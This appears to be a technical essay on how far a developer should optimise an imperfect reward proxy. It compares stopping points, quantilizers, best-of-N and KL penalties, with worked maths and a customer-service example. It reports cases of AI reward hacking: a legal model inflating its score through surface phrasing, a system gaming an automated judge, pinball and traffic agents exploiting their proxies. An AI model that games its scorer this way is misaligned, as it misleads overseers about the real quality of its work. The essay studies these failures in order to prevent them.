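# How cautious should a deployed AI system be when its true value cannot be observed?

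## The decision and the settings that express it

To train an AI system to behave well, a developer needs a number to optimise. The developer cares about the system's true value, meaning how good its behaviour is by the developer's own considered aims. Nobody observes true value in full. Careful human review comes closest, but it is slow and expensive, and one training run can generate hundreds of thousands of outputs that each need a score. Developers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for true value. For a language model, the usual proxy is a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A suite of software tests can serve as a proxy for whether code works.

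Every such score leaves something out or gets something wrong. A little optimisation against it usually improves the system, but a lot can make the system worse while the score keeps improving. The developer has to decide how far to optimise, which in practice means choosing one or more conservatism settings. A conservatism setting is any adjustable number that limits how far the score is optimised. The best setting depends on the system's true value, which cannot be observed.

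### Why true value often rises and then falls

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output or action. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, a known behaviour such as human demonstrations or an earlier version of the model. The reward model was trained on outputs like those the reference policy ordinarily produces, so among such outputs a higher score tends to go with a better answer. Early optimisation therefore tends to raise true value as well as the score.

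Suppose a score equals true value plus random error. Picking the top scorer from a pool of candidates then selects for both quality and lucky error, and the winner's lucky error tends to be larger in a bigger pool. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth. The same effect occurs in robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), the predicted scores of the chosen actions became more inflated as the pool of candidate actions grew.

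Random error alone does not explain why true value would fall, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simple case in which true value and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)) points of true value, or half a point if the variances are equal. This gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score, but it is never negative. Gao and colleagues think true value falls mostly because optimisation produces outputs of a kind the reward model was not trained on. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a system that optimises it will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. Pushing the proxy past the point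 where true value starts to fall is called overoptimization.

A developer cannot find that point by watching the proxy, because the proxy rises on both sides of it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model as it trains against a score for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. The score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that a prompt change raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

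Selecting outputs by an imperfect proxy does not always lower their true value. Wahi points out that a score equal to true value plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly, so picking the top scorer from ever larger pools does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a broad class of selection methods, true value has at most one turning point. It may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. An observer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell these cases apart.

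### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Researchers had often noticed overoptimization before 2022, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold standard". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model could score any answer at little cost, they could optimise against a proxy and measure how the gold score, their stand-in for the true value, changed.

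They optimised in two ways, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights step by step towards outputs that score well. Best-of-N keeps the weights fixed, draws N outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each output from the new policy, the calculation divides the new policy's probability by the reference policy's and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

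Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The gain in gold score then followed

- for best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

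These formulas were fitted to data, not derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They still predicted well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparison data also helped, except below about 2,000 comparisons, where the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

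Fitting a and b is a problem for a developer because it requires a gold standard. The gold model in these experiments was only a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

A developer knows how much comparison data went into the proxy, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the KL budget should depend on that amount. In the paper's model, the possible responses have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. The best achievable gain is then roughly σ√(2·min{K, log(pM)}), where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K above log(pM) adds no further gain and risks overoptimization. Because this limit grows logarithmically, ten times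 as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL budget.

Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold gain grew almost exactly with √(log M) (R² of 0.992). A fit with log M did nearly as well (0.990), so the data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root specifically. The rule also determines only how the budget should grow. The budget's level depends on p, which has to be guessed.

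### Four settings

The simplest setting is the stopping point, when training against the proxy ends. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so stopping at half the steps would produce about a quarter of the divergence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, says that the developers used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. They had found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a proxy's flaws.

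Another setting is the fraction q. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of reference-policy actions, ranked by the proxy. Suppose q = 0.1 and the reference policy is the replies that a company's staff might write. The quantilizer ranks those replies by score, discards the lowest-scoring ones that together make up nine tenths of the probability, and draws from the rest in proportion to how likely staff were to write each one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes in a formal treatment that, as q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches the highest-scoring action that the reference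 policy would ever take.

In best-of-N the setting is N itself. One draw gives the reference policy back, and each further draw adds pressure.

The last setting is the KL coefficient β, a price per nat. The developer maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the solution in closed form:

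new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(proxy score / β)

With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A very large β keeps the system at the reference policy, and a β near zero makes it maximise the proxy.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the score. If every score doubles, β must also double to leave the policy unchanged. This may partly explain why the values in use vary so much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human raters disliked the results at both β = 0 and β = 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six values and settled on 0.01 for one small model and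 0.1 for another of similar size. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 in the first stage and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from the original starting point. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), several recent works drop the penalty altogether and get better performance.

Trying several values of a setting and keeping the best works well when a trustworthy judge evaluates the results, as human raters did for InstructGPT. Without such a judge, the developer needs another reason to choose one value over another.

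### Putting the settings on one scale

The stopping point and β are closely related. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to other training choices.

The conversion for q and N can be done by hand. A q-quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and sets the rest to zero, so it multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q. The ratio of new to old probability is 1/q for every action it keeps, so the KL divergence is log(1/q).

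For best-of-N, u is an output's rank by score among the reference policy's outputs, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the density of the winner's rank as N·u^(N−1). This density is the multiplier on the reference policy's probability of an output. It peaks at N at the very top and is close to zero for most of the range. Averaging its logarithm over the winner's distribution gives a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N.

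Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each possible output is unlikely and N is not too large, as is usual for long text.

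A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference distribution. Best-of-N with N = 26 has the same divergence (3.26 − 0.96 = 2.30 nats), so the two settings are equally cautious by this measure. But the quantilizer can multiply a reply's probability by at most 10, while best-of-26 can multiply it by up to 26. If a harmful reply has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores highest, it would turn up once in 1,000 replies under the quantilizer and about once in 385 under best-of-26.

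Chi-squared divergence partly reflects this difference. It is the average multiplier over the new policy's outputs, minus one, so it penalises large increases in an action's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. It is 9 for the quantilizer and about 12.3 for best-of-26.

A cap on multipliers limits good behaviour as well as bad. If the reference policy writes an excellent reply once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer will write it at most once in 100,000. Coverage is how much probability the reference policy already gives to the desired behaviour. When coverage is low, a cautious system will rarely produce that behaviour.

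Policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can differ in how dangerous they are. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against comparing methods by it. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Wahi similarly points out that an exploit may already be close to the reference policy, where a policy can reach it even under a tight KL limit.

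### The running example

An assistant drafts replies to a company's customers. A reward model scores each draft, and under the reference policy the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. A q-quantilizer draws from the top fraction q of these drafts, where scores lie between 10 − 10q and 10, so its average score is 10 − 5q, or 9.5 at q = 0.1.

The table lists settings with roughly equal KL divergence for this example. For each setting, it shows the average proxy score and, after the multiplication sign, the largest factor by which the setting raises any reply's probability.

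| KL (nats) | Quantilizer | Best-of-N | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | q = 0.5: 7.50, ×2 | N = 4: 8.00, ×4 | β = 1.9: 8.15, ×5.3 |
| 1.4 | q = 0.25: 8.75, ×4 | N = 10: 9.09, ×10 | β = 0.92: 9.08, ×11 |
| 2.3 | q = 0.1: 9.50, ×10 | N = 26: 9.63, ×26 | β = 0.37: 9.63, ×27 |
| 4.6 | q = 0.01: 9.95, ×100 | N = 271: 9.96, ×271 | β = 0.037: 9.96, ×272 |

Best-of-N and the KL penalty give nearly the same results. The quantilizer scores slightly lower at each distance but has the advantage of a much lower cap.

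Some drafts promise refunds that the company does not owe, or confidently misstate company policy, and the reward model does not count the harm. This harm is the hidden cost, and k is its average under the reference policy, in the same points as the score. True value is the proxy score minus the hidden cost, a split that Carey also uses, so the reference policy is worth 5 − k per reply on average. The company might estimate k from complaints about past replies, but it does not know which replies have the hidden cost. If every reply has the same hidden cost, that cost averages k under every policy, and the company should maximise the proxy score. If the hidden cost is concentrated in the highest-scoring replies, perhaps because the reward model gives confident promises high scores, then optimisation multiplies the average, though a quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q as long as no hidden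 cost is negative.

Each setting can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the average proxy score on the horizontal axis and the worst-case true value, meaning the lowest true value that the company cannot rule out, on the vertical axis. The reference policy is at the left, with a score of 5 and a worst-case value of 5 − k. If k is small, optimisation at first raises both quantities, because the gain in score outweighs the extra exposure to hidden cost. The company therefore has no reason to stop before the worst-case value peaks. Beyond the peak, each further gain in score lowers the worst-case value. This downward stretch is the frontier, and trading off proxy performance against worst-case true value means choosing a point on it, between the peak and full maximisation of the proxy. If hidden costs are large enough, the peak is the reference policy itself, and any optimisation lowers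 the worst-case value.

Which place to pick depends on the developer's goal, so people who agree on the scores and on k can still disagree about q. A developer who guards against the worst case lists the true reward functions that remain possible, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the setting whose lowest value over that set is highest. This rule is called maximin for values and minimax for losses. A developer who limits regret compares each setting with the best choice someone who knew the truth could have made, and picks the setting whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. A developer who maximises expected value puts a prior, a set of probabilities, on the possible hidden costs and chooses the setting with the highest average true value. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the value that counts as good enough, and optimises the proxy only as far as needed to reach it.

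## Guarding against the worst hidden cost: quantilization and the KL penalty

The worst-case rule is part of the statistician Abraham Wald's general theory of decisions. He treated a decision under uncertainty as a game in which the decision-maker picks a procedure and an opponent with exactly opposed interests picks the state of the world where that procedure does worst. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, he used results about such games to prove that a minimax solution exists under rather weak conditions. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, his first paper on the subject already contained the idea of a least favourable prior, the probability distribution over states that leaves the decision-maker worst off.

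The opponent is hypothetical, but treating a proxy's errors as if they were hostile makes sense because optimisation favours replies that exploit them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, goes further, claiming that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies.

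Jessica Taylor's quantilizer applies worst-case reasoning to AI systems. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates her two posts on the idea to September 2015 and January 2016, around the time of her workshop paper. MIRI's summary of the paper gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A strategy that crashes the market might score very well, but human traders would rarely choose it, so a system that draws at random from the best tenth of what human traders do would rarely choose it either. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody inspects the apple first.

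Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden cost is never negative, so the proxy may overrate a reply but never underrates one. It also assumes that the cost averages k under the reference policy, but it assumes nothing about which replies carry that cost.

### Why the expected cost is at most k/q

Write D(a) for the reference policy's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for the hidden cost. A q-quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative. Adding up over all actions gives

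Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a) = k/q

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected cost. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this is at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and for a 0.01-quantilizer, at most 100 times. The bound is reached when only the top fraction q of actions have any cost. It applies to the average rather than to each draw, so a quantilizer may still send the worst reply the staff would ever write.

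No strategy under the same limit on multiplying reference probabilities gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose the limit is 10. A strategy gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring action ten times its reference probability, then doing the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. That happens after the top tenth of the reference distribution, so this strategy is the 0.1-quantilizer. Any other strategy within the limit gives some probability to a lower-scoring action that it could have given to a higher-scoring one.

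If m is the largest factor by which a strategy multiplies any action's probability, the opponent does the most damage by putting the whole hidden cost on the action with that multiplier. The expected cost is then m·k, so the strategy's worst-case true value is its average proxy score minus m·k. For each m, the quantilizer with q = 1/m has the highest average proxy score. Varying q therefore gives the best possible tradeoffs between proxy score and worst-case true value.

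A strategy that takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee, because k does not include the cost of that action. Carey, who restates Taylor's theorems with proofs, points out that when actions vary continuously, the loss is therefore unbounded for methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. In that case, each exact action has a reference probability of zero.

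### The best q in the running example

The assistant's average proxy score is 10 − 5q, and its expected hidden cost is at most k/q. Its guaranteed true value is therefore

10 − 5q − k/q

The derivative with respect to q is −5 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(k/5). The guarantee there is 10 − 2√(5k).

| q | Average proxy score | Guarantee if k = 0.05 | Guarantee if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
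| 0.5 | 7.50 | 7.40 | 7.10 |
| 0.2 | 9.00 | 8.75 | **8.00** |
| 0.1 | 9.50 | **9.00** | 7.50 |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 8.75 | 5.75 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 4.95 | −10.05 |

With k = 0.05, the best setting is q = 0.1. Setting q = 0.01 is as bad as not optimising at all (q = 1), since both guarantee 4.95. The company loses five points of score at q = 1 and risks five points of hidden cost at q = 0.01. With k = 0.2, the best setting is q = 0.2. If k is 5 or more, the formula gives a q of at least 1, and the company should use the reference policy unchanged.

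Other methods guarantee less on the same assumptions. Best-of-N averages a score of 10N/(N + 1) and makes the very top replies N times as likely, so with k = 0.05 its best setting is N = 13, which guarantees 8.64. The best KL coefficient is about 0.71, which guarantees 8.59. Both methods increase the probability of the highest-scoring replies the most, and the opponent puts the hidden cost on those replies.

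Because q depends on the square root of k, halving q is justified only if k falls to a quarter of its value. A square root also appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which assumes instead that the reward an agent observes is corrupt in a limited number of states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(share of corrupt states). If 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt, the agent should choose among states with observed rewards of 0.9 or more. A lower threshold lets in mediocre states, and a higher one leaves so few states that the corrupt ones could make up most of them.

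### What a KL coefficient assumes

Developers who train language models on human feedback mostly use a KL penalty, not a quantilizer. The penalty can also be justified as a worst-case choice, but only under a different assumption about the hidden cost.

The argument starts from an identity that Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, use to characterise the best KL-penalised policy. For any quantity c that depends on the action,

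β · log(reference average of exp(c/β)) = the largest value, over all policies, of (average c − β·KL)

No single policy can exceed the largest value. If c is the hidden cost, then for every policy

expected cost ≤ β·KL + β · log(reference average of exp(c/β))

Now suppose the reference average of exp(c/β) is at most M. The policy's true value is then at least

average proxy score − β·KL − β·log M

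Training with a KL penalty maximises the first two terms, and the third is the same for every policy. Training with coefficient β therefore maximises a lower bound on true value that holds for every hidden cost meeting the condition on M.

That condition is hard to meet because exp(c/β) grows very quickly with c. Suppose one reference reply in 100 has a hidden cost of 5 points and the rest have none, so k = 0.05. With β = 0.37, exp(5/0.37) is about 740,000 and M is about 7,400. The guarantee is then 9.63 − 0.85 − 3.30 = 5.48, only slightly above the reference policy's 4.95. For M to be at most 2 at this β, a 5-point cost could occur in no more than about one reply in 740,000. If the cost still occurs in one reply in 100, raising β to 1.2 lowers M to 1.6 and raises the guarantee to 6.9. If the probability of large costs falls more slowly than exponentially, M is infinite for every β and there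 is no guarantee.

When hidden costs are never negative, the earlier argument gives a better guarantee than the KL bound. The policy with β = 0.37 multiplies no reply's probability by more than 27, so its guarantee is 9.63 − 27 × 0.05 = 8.28. The advantage of the KL bound is that it still holds when some hidden costs are negative, meaning that the proxy underrates some replies.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reach the same guarantee by treating KL-penalised training as a game. For each policy, an imagined adversary may subtract an amount Δ from the reward of each action. Its only limit is that the reference average of exp(Δ/β) cannot exceed 1, which is the case M = 1. An adversary that lowers some rewards must therefore raise others.

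The adversary's most damaging choice is to subtract β·log(new probability / reference probability) from each reward. In the running example with β = 0.37, the best reply is about 27 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the adversary subtracts 1.22 points from its score of 10, leaving 8.78. A reply that scores 5 is now extremely unlikely, so the adversary adds 3.78 points, which also brings it to 8.78. Every reply then has the same value, and the company has no reason to shift probability between them. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition. It holds for the optimal policy under a KL penalty but not, in general, for other policies.

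They also trained agents in a small grid world, with a reward of 5 for picking up a pill and a loss of 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary could do the most harm by lowering the reward for moving towards the pill and raising the reward for moving towards the water. Agents with a strong penalty could withstand larger reductions in reward, but their penalised score was lower. Agents with a weak penalty behaved almost as if there were no adversary.

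Other divergences allow the adversary a different set of changes. Choosing a penalty and its coefficient therefore means choosing which errors in the proxy to guard against, though a developer who tunes β by trial and error may never have considered what those errors are.

### When quantilizing is the wrong choice

Taylor's guarantee fails if hidden costs can be negative. Carey examines how much of the guarantee still holds in what he calls the robust reward problem. His implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, and it averages at least −k over the human demonstrations that serve as the reference policy. The idea is that a good teacher must demonstrate anything the score leaves out. The task is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed value over every implicit reward that satisfies this condition. The answer depends on how large the hidden gains and losses on a single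 action can be.

Suppose first that losses have no limit but the hidden gain on any action is at most g. Quantilizing is still best, and it guarantees the average proxy score minus k/q minus g(1 − q)/q. Possible hidden gains make the company more cautious. With k = 0.05 and g = 0.15, the best q is 0.2, twice its value without gains, because k is now the average hidden cost minus the average hidden gain. If most replies are 0.15 points better than their scores, the rest can add about 0.2 points of hidden cost to the overall average, and the company will still see a net average of 0.05.

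The result changes if gains are unlimited but no reply can lose more than some amount L. The opponent can give an enormous hidden gain to a reply that the quantilizer has discarded, to satisfy the condition on the average, then impose the full loss L on every reply that the quantilizer keeps. A quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 then guarantees only 10 − 5q − L, while full optimisation guarantees 10 − L, so the quantilizer is never the best choice. Imitating the reference policy guarantees 5 − k because it also keeps the replies with hidden gains. With k = 0.05, the company should maximise the proxy if L is below 5.05 and imitate the reference policy if L is above 5.05.

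When gains and losses are both unbounded, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy makes some action more likely than in the demonstrations and another less likely. The opponent can assign a huge loss to the first and a huge gain to the second, sized to cancel out in the reference average.

The KL penalty's guarantee still holds in this last case, as long as the condition on M is met. A hidden gain, however large, can only lower exp(c/β) from 1 towards 0, so it cannot offset a huge loss elsewhere. But the guarantee requires the developer to assume much more about rare losses.

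If the hidden cost of a reply is always between 0 and L, full optimisation guarantees 10 − L. With k = 0.05, this is more than the quantilizer's 9.0 whenever L is below 1. So a company that is sure the hidden cost of any reply is below 1 has no worst-case reason to optimise less.

Carey's first case seems the most realistic for the customer-service assistant. A false promise could do a lot of harm, while the hidden benefit of a single reply, such as keeping a customer who was about to leave, is probably modest. The case is less plausible for systems whose ordinary actions have large effects, good or bad. MIRI notes that Taylor herself showed that quantilizers behave poorly in such settings and in repeated games, which matters for long tasks.

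### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car is between two hills, and the true reward was −1 for every time step until it reached the finish. The proxy was how far right the car was. In Hopper, the true reward was based on the distance a simulated one-legged robot covered and the time it stayed upright, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for collecting points indefinitely.

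The reference behaviour consisted of recorded human attempts at three games, with 901 at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared the quantilizers, over five training runs, with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

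The maximisers scored well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximisers every time.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. Only one, with q = 0.01 on Hopper, was substantially better than the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference on Hopper, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too strong.

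The successes also did not come where the theory predicted them. Video Pinball was the only task whose hidden rewards were never positive, so it was the only one where quantilizers had a guarantee. But quantilizers did worse than imitation there, and reducing q did not clearly raise even the proxy score. Hopper had no guarantee, but selecting for lean picked out good attempts because people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better.

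Carey gives two reasons why practice may differ from the theory. The quantilizer has only a sample of attempts, not the distribution they came from, and the trained network only approximates the selected behaviour. Both problems get worse as q shrinks. At q = 0.01, the Hopper network had about 38 attempts to learn from, and nothing in its training stops it from taking actions that no demonstrator took. The experiments are good evidence that moderate optimisation can avoid the failures of full optimisation, but they provide little evidence about whether the k/q bound holds for a trained system.

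### Can anyone know k?

The formula for q requires a value for k, which is the average harm that the proxy fails to count. *Embedded Agency* raises this objection, asking how anyone could estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. In the running example, with k = 0.05, lowering q from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the average score by 0.05 points but can add 2.5 points of hidden cost.

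The company can estimate k more easily than the true value of an optimised policy, because k is an average over the replies that staff ordinarily write. The company can take a random sample of those and examine them carefully. To know the policy's true value, it would have to judge unusual replies that the policy has not yet produced. Taylor's result also shows that, whatever k is, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the hidden harm that the company already accepts from its staff. But the company still needs some idea of k to decide whether ten times is too much.

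The answer works only for common harms. Suppose the whole of k = 0.05 comes from one reply in 10,000, which does 500 points of harm. A careful review of 1,000 random replies would miss it about 90% of the time. The company would then estimate k as zero and, following the formula, optimise as hard as it could. A larger sample would make a miss less likely, but it would not help with harms that reviewers cannot recognise. For those harms, k is as unknown as true value.

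Underestimating k tenfold loses the company about three times as much guaranteed value as overestimating it tenfold. If the company believes that k is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, it chooses q = 0.1 and guarantees only 4.5, exactly what the reference policy would have given it, when the best choice would have guaranteed 6.84. If it believes that k is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, it chooses q = 0.32 and guarantees 8.26 instead of 9.0. A company that guards against the worst case should therefore use a figure near the top of the plausible range for k, especially when the stakes are high.

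## Guarding against every true reward that fits the proxy's known accuracy

Taylor's guarantee requires a value for k and fails if the proxy also underrates some replies. Other worst-case rules have the developer state the proxy's accuracy, and they include every true reward function consistent with it in the uncertainty set. The proxy may then overrate or underrate replies. The rules below measure accuracy as an angle, a correlation or a mean squared error, and they lead to different settings.

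### Stopping before any possible true reward falls

A policy for a task with many steps can be described by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function assigns a number to each entry in this list, and the policy's value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. If each policy is a point in space, a reward function is a direction, and training moves the point in that direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because frequencies cannot be negative and must fit the way the environment works.

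*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to explain overoptimization. Inside the solid, training moves straight along the proxy's direction, so the true reward rises as long as the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to slide along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and that direction may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the risk of lowering the true reward grows.

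Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. One unit of movement raises the proxy by cos φ times the size of the reward, where size means the length of the reward's direction after removing anything that no policy can affect. The true reward could be up to θ away on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to the path. It falls if that angle exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

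proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

Training stops when the gain per unit of distance drops below half its initial rate for θ = 30°, or about a sixth of it for θ = 10°.

Before the stopping point, each step raises the value under every reward function within θ of the proxy, so the worst case rises too. The rest of the argument requires a concave path, where the gain per unit of distance never grows. On such a path, every step after the stopping point lowers the value under at least one possible true reward. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the stopping point has the best worst case on the path. If the worst case is measured as improvement over the starting policy, this is exactly right when the path bends once. If the path bends several times, a late step may lower the value under a reward function for which earlier steps raised it a lot, so the rule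 can stop somewhat before the worst case peaks.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, a walk beside a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They mixed a random true reward function with a second random one in varying proportions to create proxies at different angles to the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls.

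Stopping early lost a lot of true reward on average, from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff environment. In about four out of five cases, true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward. The losses were very uneven, with a median of only about 0.1% in the random environments, and they were smaller when θ was small. Among the cases where true reward did fall, stopping early lost less when the fall was larger. In the paper's linear fit to these cases, stopping early gains reward overall once the fall exceeds about a fifth of the attainable range, but the fit is loose (R² of 0.23).

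If θ is too large, the rule only stops too soon, but if θ is too small, the policy may in the worst case lose as much as it would with no stopping rule.

A bound on the angle is also a strong assumption for a language model. The angle gives every possible action equal weight, however rare. Almost all possible strings of text are gibberish, so the angle would mostly reflect how the reward model scores gibberish. The bound would also require the proxy to be roughly right about behaviour nobody has observed, where proxies tend to fail.

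### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system trained to maximise average speed used its self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure accuracy by r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This correlation does not limit how wrong the proxy can be about anything the reference policy never does.

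Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case for a given r. The result can be derived by splitting the true reward into two parts. First rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call them P and T. Then

T = r·P + √(1 − r²)·U

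where U also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with P. The developer knows P and r. An imagined adversary chooses U.

The adversary does harm by making U low where the new policy's multipliers on the reference probabilities are high. But U must be uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary cannot exploit any part of the multiplier that is linear in the proxy score. If p is the new policy's average of P and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, then removing the constant and linear parts from the multiplier leaves a remainder whose mean square is χ² − p².

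The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares. The adversary can therefore lower the average of U by at most √(χ² − p²), which it does by making U proportional to the remainder with its sign reversed. The guaranteed true reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy, is

r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

Dividing this by r gives a proxy score minus a penalty weighted by √(1 − r²)/r. The weight is 2.29 at r = 0.4 and 0.48 at r = 0.9.

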